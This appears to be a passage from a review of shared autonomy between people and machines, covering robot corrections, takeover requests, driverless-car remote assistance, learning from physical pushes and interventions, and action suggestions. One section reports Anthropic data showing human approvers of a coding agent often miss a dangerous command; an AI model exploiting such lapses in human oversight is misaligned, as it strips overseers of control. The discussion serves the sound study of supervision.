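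Losey and O'Malley (2018) developed a method that lets a person reshape a robot arm's planned trajectory by pushing the arm. The push changes the arm's current motion whether or not the robot also learns from it for next time. Some systems limit the changes a person can make. In their survey, Hagenow and colleagues describe one by Shen and colleagues in which the person uses a haptic device and a safety filter allows only safe changes to the robot's model of the task.

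### Taking over, and waiting for a request

Some faults are too large to fix with an adjustment. If the sander has caught on a nail, the person may need to take over, free the sander and then hand control back.

A person can take over on their own initiative or because the machine requests help. The main difference is that a person who has to notice faults must keep watching, while one who can rely on the machine to raise an alarm can do other work. Hagenow and colleagues use this distinction in their survey. Methods for "minimising human input" assume that a person is monitoring the robot or giving input as needed, while methods for "minimising human time" let the person attend to something else.

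This makes the idle time in the vinyl study harder to interpret. Participants gave no input for about 88% of the task, and the researchers suggested that people could do a second job during that time. But that would be safe only if they knew when the next fault was coming or something alerted them to it.

Many systems request help at fixed phases of a task. A surgical robot might do the simpler steps and hand the suturing to the surgeon every time. Other robots get the person's input before they start, for example by asking how to grasp an object. Because people know in advance when the robot will need them, they can plan around it. But the robot requests help whether or not it needs any. Even if it would get the suturing wrong only occasionally, the surgeon still has to do all of it.

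Other systems monitor their own confidence. They might seek help when the robot departs from its intended path, can't find a good plan or has a low estimated chance of success. One recent system uses a large language model that has examples of situations in which a robot should get help. These methods can leave the person alone when the task is going well, but control may switch back and forth often if confidence rises and falls.

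A confidence trigger also needs a threshold. Suppose a request takes 1 minute of the person's time, a ruined board wastes 50 minutes, and help always saves the board. The robot should request help whenever the chance of ruining the board is above 2%. If it estimates the chance at 5% when it is really 1%, each request takes a minute of the person's time and saves half a minute on average. If it estimates 1% when the chance is really 10%, it never requests help, and the person loses an average of 5 minutes per board.

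Even an accurate estimate can come too late. If a person needs 8 seconds to look up, understand the problem and take the controls, a warning 3 seconds before the wood scorches is useless. A lower threshold gives more warning but produces more unnecessary requests. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents have to allow for the delay before a person responds and for actions that may already be under way. A robot that can safely pause has a much easier problem, because a late response then only delays the task.

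### One person, several machines

If robots need help only occasionally, one person may be able to serve several, but two might need help at once. Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated Multi-Robot Shared Autonomy Based on Scheduling and Demonstrations*, tried to prevent this for two robots sanding separate pieces. Stopping mid-pass to wait for help can spoil the surface, so the system scheduled the work to have only one robot at a time doing something that might need correction.

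To build the schedule, the system estimates how likely a correction is at each moment of the task. It bases its first estimate on the expert demonstrations. If the experts hardly varied at some point, the robot probably needs no help there. After each run, the system updates the estimate based on whether the operator corrected the robot.

For example, suppose the system begins by treating every correction rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at a certain point. It will count the robot as confident there once it is 95% sure that the rate is below 10%. After n runs without a correction, the probability that the rate is below 10% is

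1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹,

which first passes 0.95 at n = 28. (The thresholds are invented, but the system uses this type of calculation.) Once enough of the task has passed the test, one robot can do its confident parts while the operator attends to the other. The schedule also leaves a margin in case a correction slows one robot down or speeds it up.

In simulation, the robots at first worked mostly one after the other and ended up alternating their difficult passes. Ten people aged 18 to 24 then used a prototype to sand paint off acrylic, once with the robots working in turn and once with the final parallel schedule. The parallel schedule took significantly less time and did not significantly change how much paint came off, though a test with ten people can't rule out a modest loss of quality. Participants also had more idle time with the parallel schedule, even though one aim of the method was to make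 better use of the operator.

The task suited the method unusually well. Each robot moved slowly between passes, which gave the operator plenty of time to attend to the other, and only the first three of the four passes needed correction. The method also assumes that the kinds of variation don't change. Once the system marks part of the task as confident, the operator can no longer correct the robot there, so the system would get no evidence of a new fault.

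Larger fleets usually can't coordinate their work this closely. Hagenow and colleagues' survey describes mobile robots that request supervision when they can't find a good plan. Swamy and colleagues use an operator's choices about which robots to help in a small group to predict which ones that person would help in a large fleet. This approach draws on the operator's judgement about when a robot is in trouble, but it would also reproduce that person's blind spots.

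### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxis use the same arrangement on public roads. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, distinguishes *remote assistance* from *remote driving*. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless car in a situation it can't manage, but the car still does the driving. In remote driving, the person does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time.

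Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it uses only remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car sends a request, a staff member responds with advice, and the car can use or reject it. Staff don't continuously monitor the cars. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

This ratio gives a rough limit on how much help the cars could get. If all 3,000 were driving and each member of staff helped one car at a time, each car could get help for an average of at most 2.3% of the time, or 1.4 minutes an hour. The limit would be higher with fewer cars on the road. Even when the average is well below the limit, a problem that stops many cars at once, such as a failed set of traffic lights, could leave many of them waiting for help.

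The line between advice and driving isn't perfectly sharp. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 miles an hour to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo told Congress that this had happened only in training. Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, as Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies.

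Delay matters more when a remote worker drives the car than when they only advise it. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car going 30 miles an hour travels about 2 metres in the shorter time and 3.4 in the longer, so a remote driver would be steering by outdated video. A stationary car can usually wait a quarter of a second for advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

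All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff help the cars. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether the cars request help too often or compare the companies' progress. Even with the figure, a low rate could mean either that the cars need little help or that they fail to detect when they need it.

The companies also assured the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. This shows a weakness in the safeguard, though one case can't establish how often such errors happen. A car can reject bad advice only if it has other evidence that the advice is wrong, but it requests help when its own evidence isn't good enough.

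### Interruptions and questions in software agents

Developers of software agents have begun to publish the kind of figures that the car companies withhold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. The agent works in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, stops to ask something or is interrupted. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, the default settings required the user to approve each action.

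New users, with about 10 sessions behind them, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in over 40%. Anthropic attributes these differences to beginners checking each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs changing.

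The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it has some ability to recognise when it is uncertain, but Anthropic warns that its questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

People and the agent also stopped the work for different reasons. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of interruptions, people already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the agent makes mistakes.

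Claude itself sorted these reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. The data also come from one product, used mostly for programming, where people can test the result before relying on it, whereas the operator of a sanding robot can't undo a scorch.

### Losing track while monitoring

An old objection to all these arrangements is that people are bad at supervising a machine that usually works. Abbink and colleagues worry that in traded control, people who act as a backup lose track of the situation. The same concern applies to someone who waits beside a sander with a hand on the knob.

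Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected the agent's actions during a coding task. The researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

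Anthropic published the study to support replacing human approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who approved everything quickly may have reached 50 requests sooner. Still, these limitations are unlikely to fully explain such a low rejection rate. Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asks for independent confirmation of other safety claims in it but accepts that this kind of fatigue is real.

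Anthropic's data on experienced users partly counter the objection that people stop paying attention as they come to trust the agent. Experienced users interrupted more, while one would expect inattentive users to interrupt less. On this view, people supervise better when they can watch the work and step in than when they must approve every action. However, experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more interruptions. The objection is also about how often people should have stepped in, which the data do not measure.

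Another response is to keep the person active. Corrective shared autonomy partly does this, because the person adjusts the work during the task instead of waiting for a breakdown. But in the vinyl task people were active for only an eighth of the time, and the average trial lasted two minutes. Trials that short can't show whether people would still notice a crease after three hours.

Waymo's staff respond to requests instead of monitoring the cars, which avoids the problem of keeping their attention on a car for long periods. But they come to each problem without having seen what led up to it. Mirsky and colleagues note that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Someone helping a stationary car can have time to study the scene, but someone helping a sander in the middle of a pass doesn't. This is a reason to have a person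 watch the sander, despite the risk that their attention will wander.

People may also pay more attention when the machine gives them fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the agent's plans. Some of this gap must arise because most single actions are routine and a plan contains more to disagree with. To find out whether people also examine plans more carefully, researchers would have to hide a dangerous step in a plan, as they did with the commands.

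## Assistance to the machine: what a correction tells it

A robot arm is carrying a mug across a table when a person pushes the arm to the left. The push changes the arm's movement, as the corrections described so far do, but it is also evidence about what was wrong. The person might want the robot to keep mugs away from the laptop on the right, or might know that a skilled operator would go left from this position. Or there might be a glass behind the laptop, where the robot's camera can't detect it.

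A correction can reveal the objective, the right action or the state of the world. A robot that learns from a person's push, rather than only giving way to it, has to choose between these interpretations because they lead to different behaviour once the person lets go.

### What the person wants

The usual way to make a robot arm safe to push is *impedance control*, in which the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues objected that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong. In their example, a robot carries a mug so high above a table that the mug would break if it slipped. The person pushes the arm down, but under impedance control it rises again when released, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over.

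Their method changes the robot's objective instead. It assumes that the reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum of features,

R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Each Φ scores the whole path on one feature, such as closeness to the table, and each weight θ measures how much that feature matters to the person. The robot knows the features but not the weights. Bajcsy and colleagues describe this as a POMDP in which the weights are the hidden part of the state and the pushes are observations. The problem resembles inferring a goal from joystick movements, except that the person can care about how the robot gets there as well as where it goes.

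Solving the POMDP exactly would take too long for an arm that has to respond during the push. The robot therefore keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief, and it plans as if the true weights will become known after the next step, the same shortcut as in hindsight optimization. It responds to each push in four steps:

1. Bend the planned path ξ_R in the direction of the push to get ξ_H, the path the person presumably wants.
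2. Score both paths on every feature.
3. Shift the weights towards the features of the bent path: θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].
4. Plan a new path with the new weights.

Suppose the planned path scores 0.2 for closeness to the table and the bent path scores 0.5. If the feature's weight starts at 0 and α, which sets the size of the update, is 1, the weight rises to 0.3. The robot then plans the rest of the movement with this weight, so the mug stays lower after the person lets go.

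The update follows from looking for the weights that best explain all the pushes so far. Under the method's approximations, these are the weights that maximise

Σ θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − |θ − θ₀|²/2α,

where the sum runs over the pushes and θ₀ is the robot's initial estimate. The first part rewards weights that make the person's paths better than the robot's. The second keeps the estimate from moving too far on little evidence. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + αΣ[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)], which is the update in step 3 applied once for each push.

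Ten people tested the method on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. In separate tasks, the arm tilted the cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning significantly reduced how hard and how long people pushed, and brought the arm's path closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, people rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 with impedance control. Ratings of its predictability did not improve (4.7 with learning and 4.9 without). One participant said that after a hard push the arm would sometimes "fall into another mode and then do things correctly".

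The comparison favoured learning because an arm under impedance control can't retain a correction. The researchers also chose the objective and showed participants the path to aim for, and the robot had only one weight to learn. The study is good evidence that people can teach a robot one preference by pushing it, but weaker evidence that they can teach it preferences that are vague or involve several features.

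A method that reshapes the path without learning the objective, like Losey and O'Malley's from 2018, is a tougher baseline. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared it with learning the objective in a simulation where a robot carried coffee over a laptop. With learning, the robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. Reshaping took more corrections because each one changed only the nearby part of the path. A learned objective can also apply to obstacles the robot hasn't reached yet, so if a person pushes the arm away from one, the robot will keep further from the next.

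### Corrections the person didn't mean

It is hard to push an arm with seven joints precisely, so someone who pushes the mug down may also tilt it. If the mug's score for staying upright falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the update lowers the weight on that feature from, say, 0.5 to 0.4. The robot then gives less priority to avoiding spills, although the person only wanted the mug lower.

Losey and colleagues therefore tried changing only one weight per push, the one for the feature whose score had changed most. In the example, closeness to the table changed by 0.3 and uprightness by 0.1, so the robot would update only the weight for closeness. In a simulation with a clumsy person, this reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

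The results with twelve real people were more mixed. When the cup was both too high and at the wrong angle, changing one weight at a time produced a more accurate objective. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the angle weight but learned the height weight less accurately. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants noticed that they had less to undo. But the method had no significant overall effect on the quality of the arm's path, or on how long or how hard people pushed. The main benefit was in what the robot had learned by the end, which would matter more in a longer task.

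Both versions treat each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this limitation by looking for connections between pushes. For instance, someone might lift the mug to clear the laptop's screen and lower it again on the other side. The lift alone would suggest that the person likes mugs carried high.

No version can learn a preference about something that isn't among the robot's features. If the person pushes the mug away from a plant and the robot has no feature for plants, the update still changes the weights of whatever else the push affected, such as the distance to the table. This is much like a goal missing from the robot's list, and Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the relevant features were known. Combining pushes with other feedback doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. According to *Unified Learning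 from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that learns from several kinds of feedback needs either prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best path.

### What the robot should have done

A robot can also treat a correction as an example to copy, without working out what the person wants. The simplest method of this kind, *behavioural cloning*, records an expert's actions and trains a policy to reproduce them. However, a small error can take the robot into a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it is likely to make a bigger one. A car trained on recordings from the middle of the road has no example of what to do after drifting towards the edge.

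DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method from 2011, addresses this weakness. The robot runs its own policy, and the expert then labels every state it visited with the action they would have taken. The robot adds these labels to its data, retrains and runs again. If the robot drifts towards the edge, the next round of training includes examples of steering back.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Expert Intervention Learning* that the number of demonstrations behavioural cloning requires can grow with the square of the task's length, while the number of labels DAgger requires grows only in proportion to the length. If a task becomes ten times as long, behavioural cloning can require a hundred times as much data, while DAgger requires ten times as much.

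DAgger is hard on the expert, who has to label every state, including many that a competent driver would never get into. The labels also don't move the car while it is driving, so experts can't feel the effect of their steering and tend to respond late and then overcorrect.

A variant called HG-DAgger instead lets the expert take over, and trains the robot to copy only what the expert does while in control. This is easier for the expert, but Spencer and colleagues show that a robot could copy every recovery perfectly and still keep needing to recover. It would learn to swerve away from a wall, but nothing in its training would discourage it from approaching the wall.

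Their own method, expert intervention learning, also uses the timing of each takeover. It sorts the recorded states and actions into three groups:

- those well before the takeover, which it treats as good enough;
- those just before the takeover, which it treats as bad;
- the expert's own actions, which it tries to copy.

The robot learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The score is a cost here, so lower is better. The three groups turn into three conditions:

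- Q(s, a) ≤ B for good-enough actions;
- Q(s, a) > B for bad ones;
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) where a is the expert's action and a′ is any other.

The threshold B can be any fixed number, and Spencer and colleagues use 0. In training, the robot adjusts the score to break these conditions as little as possible. It then drives by choosing the action with the lowest score.

Suppose the car drives for 60 steps before the expert takes over, steers for 10 and hands control back. If the last 15 steps before the takeover count as bad, the car gets 45 good-enough examples, 15 bad ones and 10 to copy. HG-DAgger would use only the expert's 10.

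Spencer and colleagues tested the methods on a real one-tenth-scale car, which had to learn to turn right at a sharp corner. The table shows how many samples (time steps) each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerkily it steered after all 24 rounds of training.

| Method | Samples from the expert | Samples in total | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
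| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert intervention learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

On the real car, behavioural cloning steered smoothly but never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger learned to avoid them soonest, with half the total samples of expert intervention learning, but the car wove about because most of its examples were abrupt recoveries. Expert intervention learning took longer and drove much more like a person. In simulation it needed less expert data and fewer total samples than the other methods, but the results on the real car show that its advantage depends on what one measures.

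The timing of an intervention can be informative in manipulation as well as driving. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) relies on the observation that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a part of the task that leaves little room for error, and to hand back control once the robot is through. Their interventions therefore show where the difficult part is and how to do it. The method gives these interventions extra weight when it trains the policy.

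### When the expert does nothing

The most original part of Spencer and colleagues' method is that it also treats an expert's inaction as feedback. If the expert is watching and doesn't take over, the robot's action was probably acceptable, though not necessarily the best one or what the expert would have done. The method therefore only requires the score to stay below a threshold, and leaves the robot free to choose among acceptable actions.

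Spencer and colleagues also prove that the timing of interventions is enough for the robot to learn to avoid them. An expert who only pressed an emergency stop would still provide useful data, but no examples of how to recover.

All this assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the range of acceptable behaviour, but people need time to react. If a person takes over two seconds after a mistake begins and the robot marks only the last second as bad, it will record the first second of the mistake as good enough. In the car experiments, the 15 steps marked as bad lasted much longer than the expert's reaction time. If the person is tired or watching several robots, the robot might need to mark a longer period as bad.

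How readily the expert intervenes also matters. In simulation, a moderate threshold worked best. An expert who took over too readily kept the robot from making mistakes it could have learned from, and one who rarely took over gave it too little to learn from.

Inconsistency is harder to fix. In another simulation, a neural network acted as the expert and often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. The robot learned quickly at first, but its performance levelled off at a lower level. Spencer and colleagues suggest the same might happen with a novice, since the human expert in their car experiment had trained to intervene at about the same level of danger each time.

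Inattention could do more damage, because a robot can wrongly treat it as approval. In the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, most testers approved a dangerous command, so an agent that learned from approvals in the same way would usually have recorded the command as acceptable.

More recent work tries to model why the person didn't intervene. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robot policies from interventions, points out that earlier methods either place fixed conditions on the periods without an intervention, as Spencer and colleagues do, or use rules of thumb to decide how to weight them. MILE instead models how interventions occur and how satisfied the user is. Its evaluation covered simulated tasks, a real manipulation task and a study with human participants. A model like this could account for someone who is mildly dissatisfied but doesn't think the problem is worth taking over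 for. It would still have to model the person accurately, and people who rarely intervene provide little evidence about what would make them do so.

The problem of consistency is especially clear with ordinary drivers. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) interprets drivers' takeovers using the division into good and bad states from expert intervention learning. The bad states run from shortly before the driver takes over until shortly before the driver hands back control. But the paper doesn't use expert intervention learning to train the car, partly because such methods work well only when a human expert intervenes consistently. They also learn one general way of driving, while the paper aims to satisfy a particular driver.

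### What the robot doesn't know about the world

Both approaches so far treat a correction as evidence of a fault in the robot's objective or policy. But a robot with the right objective and a good policy may still choose badly because it lacks information. Asmar and Kochenderfer start from such a case, in which a pilot knows another aircraft is to the left and an air traffic controller recommends turning left. The pilot considers what could make a left turn sensible, such as high ground ahead, rather than concluding that flying towards other aircraft is good.

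The method applies the same reasoning to a machine. It assumes that the person and the machine have the same goal, so a surprising suggestion probably means the person has information the machine lacks. The machine updates its belief and then chooses its own action.

The update is an ordinary POMDP belief update with one extra factor. Suppose the machine takes action a and the state changes from s to s′. The machine then gets an observation o from its sensors and a suggestion g from the person. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in s′ is proportional to

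P(g | s′, history) · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where b is the old belief, and "history" stands for everything that happened before the suggestion. Asmar and Kochenderfer then assume that the suggestion depends only on the current state. The history drops out of the first factor, which leaves

b′(s′) ∝ P(g | s′) · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts the world's new state, the middle factor accounts for the sensor readings, and the first factor accounts for the suggestion. If no suggestion arrives, the machine leaves out the first factor. If several people make suggestions, each suggestion adds a factor.

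The machine still needs P(g | s′), the probability that the person would make this suggestion in a given state. It has no model of the person, so it substitutes its own policy π. In effect, it identifies the states in which it would have recommended the same action. Asmar and Kochenderfer offer two versions of this calculation.

The *scaled rational* version assumes that the person recommends the policy's action with probability τ and is equally likely to recommend any of the others:

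P(g | s) = τ if g = π(s), and (1 − τ)/(|A| − 1) otherwise.

Here |A| is the number of possible actions, and τ is how far the machine trusts the person.

Suppose a robot is chasing an opponent it can't see. It can move north, south, east or west, or try to tag the opponent. It believes that the opponent is to the north with probability 0.5, to the west with 0.3 and to the east with 0.2, and its policy is to move towards the opponent. With a trust of 0.75, each action the policy wouldn't choose has a probability of 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The person suggests "west", and the robot multiplies:

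- north: 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.03125;
- west: 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225;
- east: 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.0125.

Dividing by the total, 0.26875, raises the probability of west to about 0.84 and lowers north to 0.12 and east to 0.05. The robot now goes west because it has changed its estimate of where the opponent is.

The robot can also reject a suggestion. If it had begun with probabilities of 0.97 for north, 0.01 for west and 0.02 for east, the same suggestion would have raised west only to about 0.11, and the robot would still have gone north. With a trust of 0.2, all five actions would be equally likely to be suggested in every state, so the suggestion would have no effect.

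The scaled version treats every departure from the policy as equally unlikely, whether it is a near miss or a blunder. The *noisy rational* version makes a suggestion more likely the better it is:

P(g | s) = exp(λQ(s, g)) / Σₐ exp(λQ(s, a)).

Here Q is a value again, so higher is better, and λ sets how reliably the person picks good actions.

Suppose, with invented values, that going towards the opponent is worth 5 and any other action is worth 2. The exception is that if the opponent is to the north, going west is worth 4.5 because it leads round an obstacle. With λ = 1, the person suggests "west" with probability 0.83 if the opponent is to the west, 0.35 if it is to the north and 0.04 if it is to the east. The machine's belief that the opponent is to the west rises only from 0.3 to 0.58, because the person could easily have made the same suggestion with the opponent to the north.

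Bajcsy and colleagues begin with almost the same formula for pushes, in which a person is more likely to push in a direction that leads to a high Q. They treat the robot's position as known and use the push to infer the objective, while Asmar and Kochenderfer treat the objective as known and use the suggestion to infer the state.

### Action suggestions in simulation

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested their method on two standard problems. One, called Tag, is the chase in the example. In the other, RockSample, a robot explores a grid to collect valuable rocks. It knows where the rocks are but not which are good. Collecting a good rock earns 10 points, collecting a bad one loses 10, and leaving the grid earns 10. The robot can test a rock from a distance, but the test is less reliable when the rock is farther away.

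A program that knew the true state sent the suggestions, one at every step. The table shows results for RockSample(8, 4, 10, −1), which has an 8 × 8 grid, four rocks and a penalty of one point for each test. The last column counts only suggestions that differed from what the robot was about to do.

| Robot | Average reward | Differing suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 10.1 | – |
| Follows every suggestion | 16.9 | 8.4 |
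| Scaled rational, trust 0.99 | 16.4 | 2.8 |
| Scaled rational, trust 0.75 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Noisy rational, λ = 5 | 16.4 | 4.6 |

The scaled version got nearly all the benefit with a third of the suggestions. If a suggestion leads the robot to believe that a rock is good, the robot can go there without further suggestions, whereas a robot that only follows suggestions learns nothing about the rock and needs another suggestion at the next step.

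The saving was much smaller in Tag. Following every suggestion raised the reward from −10.7 to −1.6 with 3.7 differing suggestions, and the scaled version reached −1.8 with 3.1. The saving was probably smaller because the opponent keeps moving, so information about its position soon goes out of date, whereas a rock's quality does not change.

The low count of suggestions may understate the work a person would have to do. The program sent a suggestion at every step, and the robot ignored those that matched its own plan. A person would have to either send a suggestion at every step or know what the robot was about to do. Agreement could also be informative, much like an expert's decision not to take over. Asmar and Kochenderfer left agreement out because including it made a negligible difference in these problems, though they expect it to matter in others.

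A suggester that knows everything is also unrealistic, so the experiments included some with partial knowledge. One began with a probability of 0.75 that each good rock was good and 0.25 that each bad one was good. Following its suggestions earned a reward of 13.7, compared with 14.6 for the scaled version with a trust of 0.99. Another suggester recognised every good rock but was undecided about the bad ones. Following its suggestions earned 16.0, compared with 15.2 for the scaled version. A suggester that knew no more than the robot never disagreed with it and didn't help.

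Robots that updated their beliefs in response to suggestions could still do better than a robot without help when more than half the suggestions were random, while a robot that obeyed every suggestion did badly. A random suggestion often makes no sense given what the robot already believes, so it has little influence, and later suggestions and observations can correct any errors it causes.

People's mistakes are rarely random in this way. Someone who has confused two rocks will recommend the wrong one repeatedly. In the chase example, if the opponent hadn't moved, a second "west" would raise the robot's belief from 0.84 to 0.98, even if the person was only repeating the first suggestion. The update counts the two suggestions as separate evidence because it assumes that each depends only on the current state. The suggesters with partial knowledge only partly test the effect of repeated mistakes,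 because they had lasting beliefs but none began with beliefs that were more wrong than right.

The method has no defence against someone who wants the robot to fail. If a person kept recommending a bad rock, the robot would conclude that the rock was good, because it interprets advice as coming from someone who shares its objective. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge this, describing the method as robust to suboptimal suggestions but "not resilient to bad actors". Lower trust reduces the harm a bad suggester can do but also makes good suggestions less useful.

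### One push, three conclusions

With the mug, all three readings can lead the arm to move left at first, and the differences appear later. Suppose that the next day the laptop is on the left side of the table and there is no glass.

| Reading of the push | What the robot learns | What it does the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The person wants mugs kept away from laptops | Passes the laptop at a greater distance, further to the right |
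| Action | From this position, go left | Goes left, towards the laptop |
| State of the world | Something is probably in the way on the right | Takes its original route once its belief in the obstacle has faded |

If the person was worried about the laptop but the robot interpreted the push as evidence of a hidden object, it may look behind the laptop, find nothing and return to its original route. The person then has to push again, which is the same frustration as with impedance control, although the robot did learn something from the first push.

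The opposite mistake lasts longer. If the person was pushing the mug away from the glass and the robot changed its objective to stay farther from laptops, it will take needlessly long routes around them even after the glass is gone. The current task may also still be unsafe. Because the robot has learned nothing about the glass, it could plan a new path that stays well away from the laptop but hits the glass from the other side.

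A robot can copy the person's action without inferring whether the person was thinking of a laptop or a glass, as long as the next situation is similar in the ways that matter. But if the laptop is on the right in every training example, the examples fit both "go left" and "go away from the laptop". More examples with different arrangements would help distinguish the two.

A single push often can't settle which explanation is right. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the person disliking mugs near laptops and 0.1 to a glass being hidden behind the laptop. If both would make the person equally likely to push left, the first explanation is still three times as likely as the second after the push. To tell them apart, the robot could ask the person or look for evidence that the explanations predict differently, such as a better view behind the laptop or what the person does when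 the laptop is somewhere else.

If a robot learns the wrong thing from a correction, the harm depends partly on how long it acts on what it learned. It can revise a belief about a glass as soon as its camera has a clear view, but a change to its objective could affect every later task. Bajcsy and colleagues applied what their robot learned to the rest of the current task and left open when it should carry a learned objective over to new tasks.

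## What each category assumes

The arm that reaches for a cup has to work out which cup the person wants, while the robot that sands a board starts with a plan. The person steers the arm with a joystick throughout, but the technician uses the knob to correct the sander only when something goes wrong. Some of these differences are necessary for a system to belong to its category, while others are just common in the systems researchers have built.

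| Question | Assistance to the human | Assistance to the machine | Does the category require this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the goal? | The person | The machine has a goal or plan, which the person may share or want to change | Yes for the person's goal, no for a shared one |
| Who knows more about the world? | Often the machine | Often the person | No |
| Who could do the task alone? | Often the person, slowly or badly | Usually the machine, apart from some faults | No |
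| Whose action is the default? | The person's | The machine's | Nearly always |
| Who has the final say? | Either | Either | No |
| What counts as success? | The person does better, or needs less effort | The machine does better, now or later | No |

### Whose goal it is

*Helping People Through Space and Time*, a review of more than 200 papers on assistive robots, describes such robots as "autonomous in action but subordinate in goal". The robot can choose how to help, but the person decides the goal. Assistance to the human requires the robot to follow that goal, because an arm that fetched the left cup for someone who wanted the right one wouldn't be assisting them.

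The same description fits the sander, since the technician wants a smooth board and the robot works towards one. The review accepts this overlap. It treats assistance as a perspective one can take on almost any robot, because in a broad sense every robot exists to help someone. The categories usually differ in when the machine gets the goal, but they don't have to. In Collier and colleagues' study of the sense of agency, the arm was helping the person even though it had the correct goal in advance.

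Ways of helping a machine differ in what they assume about goals. Action suggestions, which Asmar and Kochenderfer study, assume that the person and the machine want the same thing. Bajcsy and colleagues allow for the robot having the wrong objective. The sander's controller needs neither assumption, because it adds the 3 newtons the person asked for, whatever the reason.

### Knowledge and competence

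An adviser is useful only if they sometimes have information the machine lacks. Asmar and Kochenderfer allow the adviser and the machine to receive different information. For corrective shared autonomy, Hagenow and colleagues also assume that the person knows the robot's plan. A technician who didn't know that the sander was about to make a second pass might waste effort on a rough patch the machine would have smoothed anyway.

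But the person doesn't need to know exactly what the machine should do. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot arm that could do most of a task, such as stacking trays, but often failed at the last, most precise step. A person nudged the arm with a handheld controller in about 8 to 10 runs of each task. The robot learned from the nudges when it was likely to need correcting and which combinations of joint movements to try. It then found the corrections by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task.

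Across three tasks, the arm succeeded in 12 of 36 trials before this training and 27 of 36 after it. A version trained to copy the nudges succeeded in 11. That version was at a disadvantage because it had to set all seven joints separately, while the better one used two or three combinations of them. Still, the result suggests that a person can recognise where a robot is going wrong without being able to demonstrate the right movement.

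When the machine helps the human, information is usually divided between them differently. The person knows which cup they want, and the robotic arm may measure the distance to it more accurately. But the machine doesn't always have better information about the surroundings, since a wheelchair user might notice a wet floor that the chair's sensors miss.

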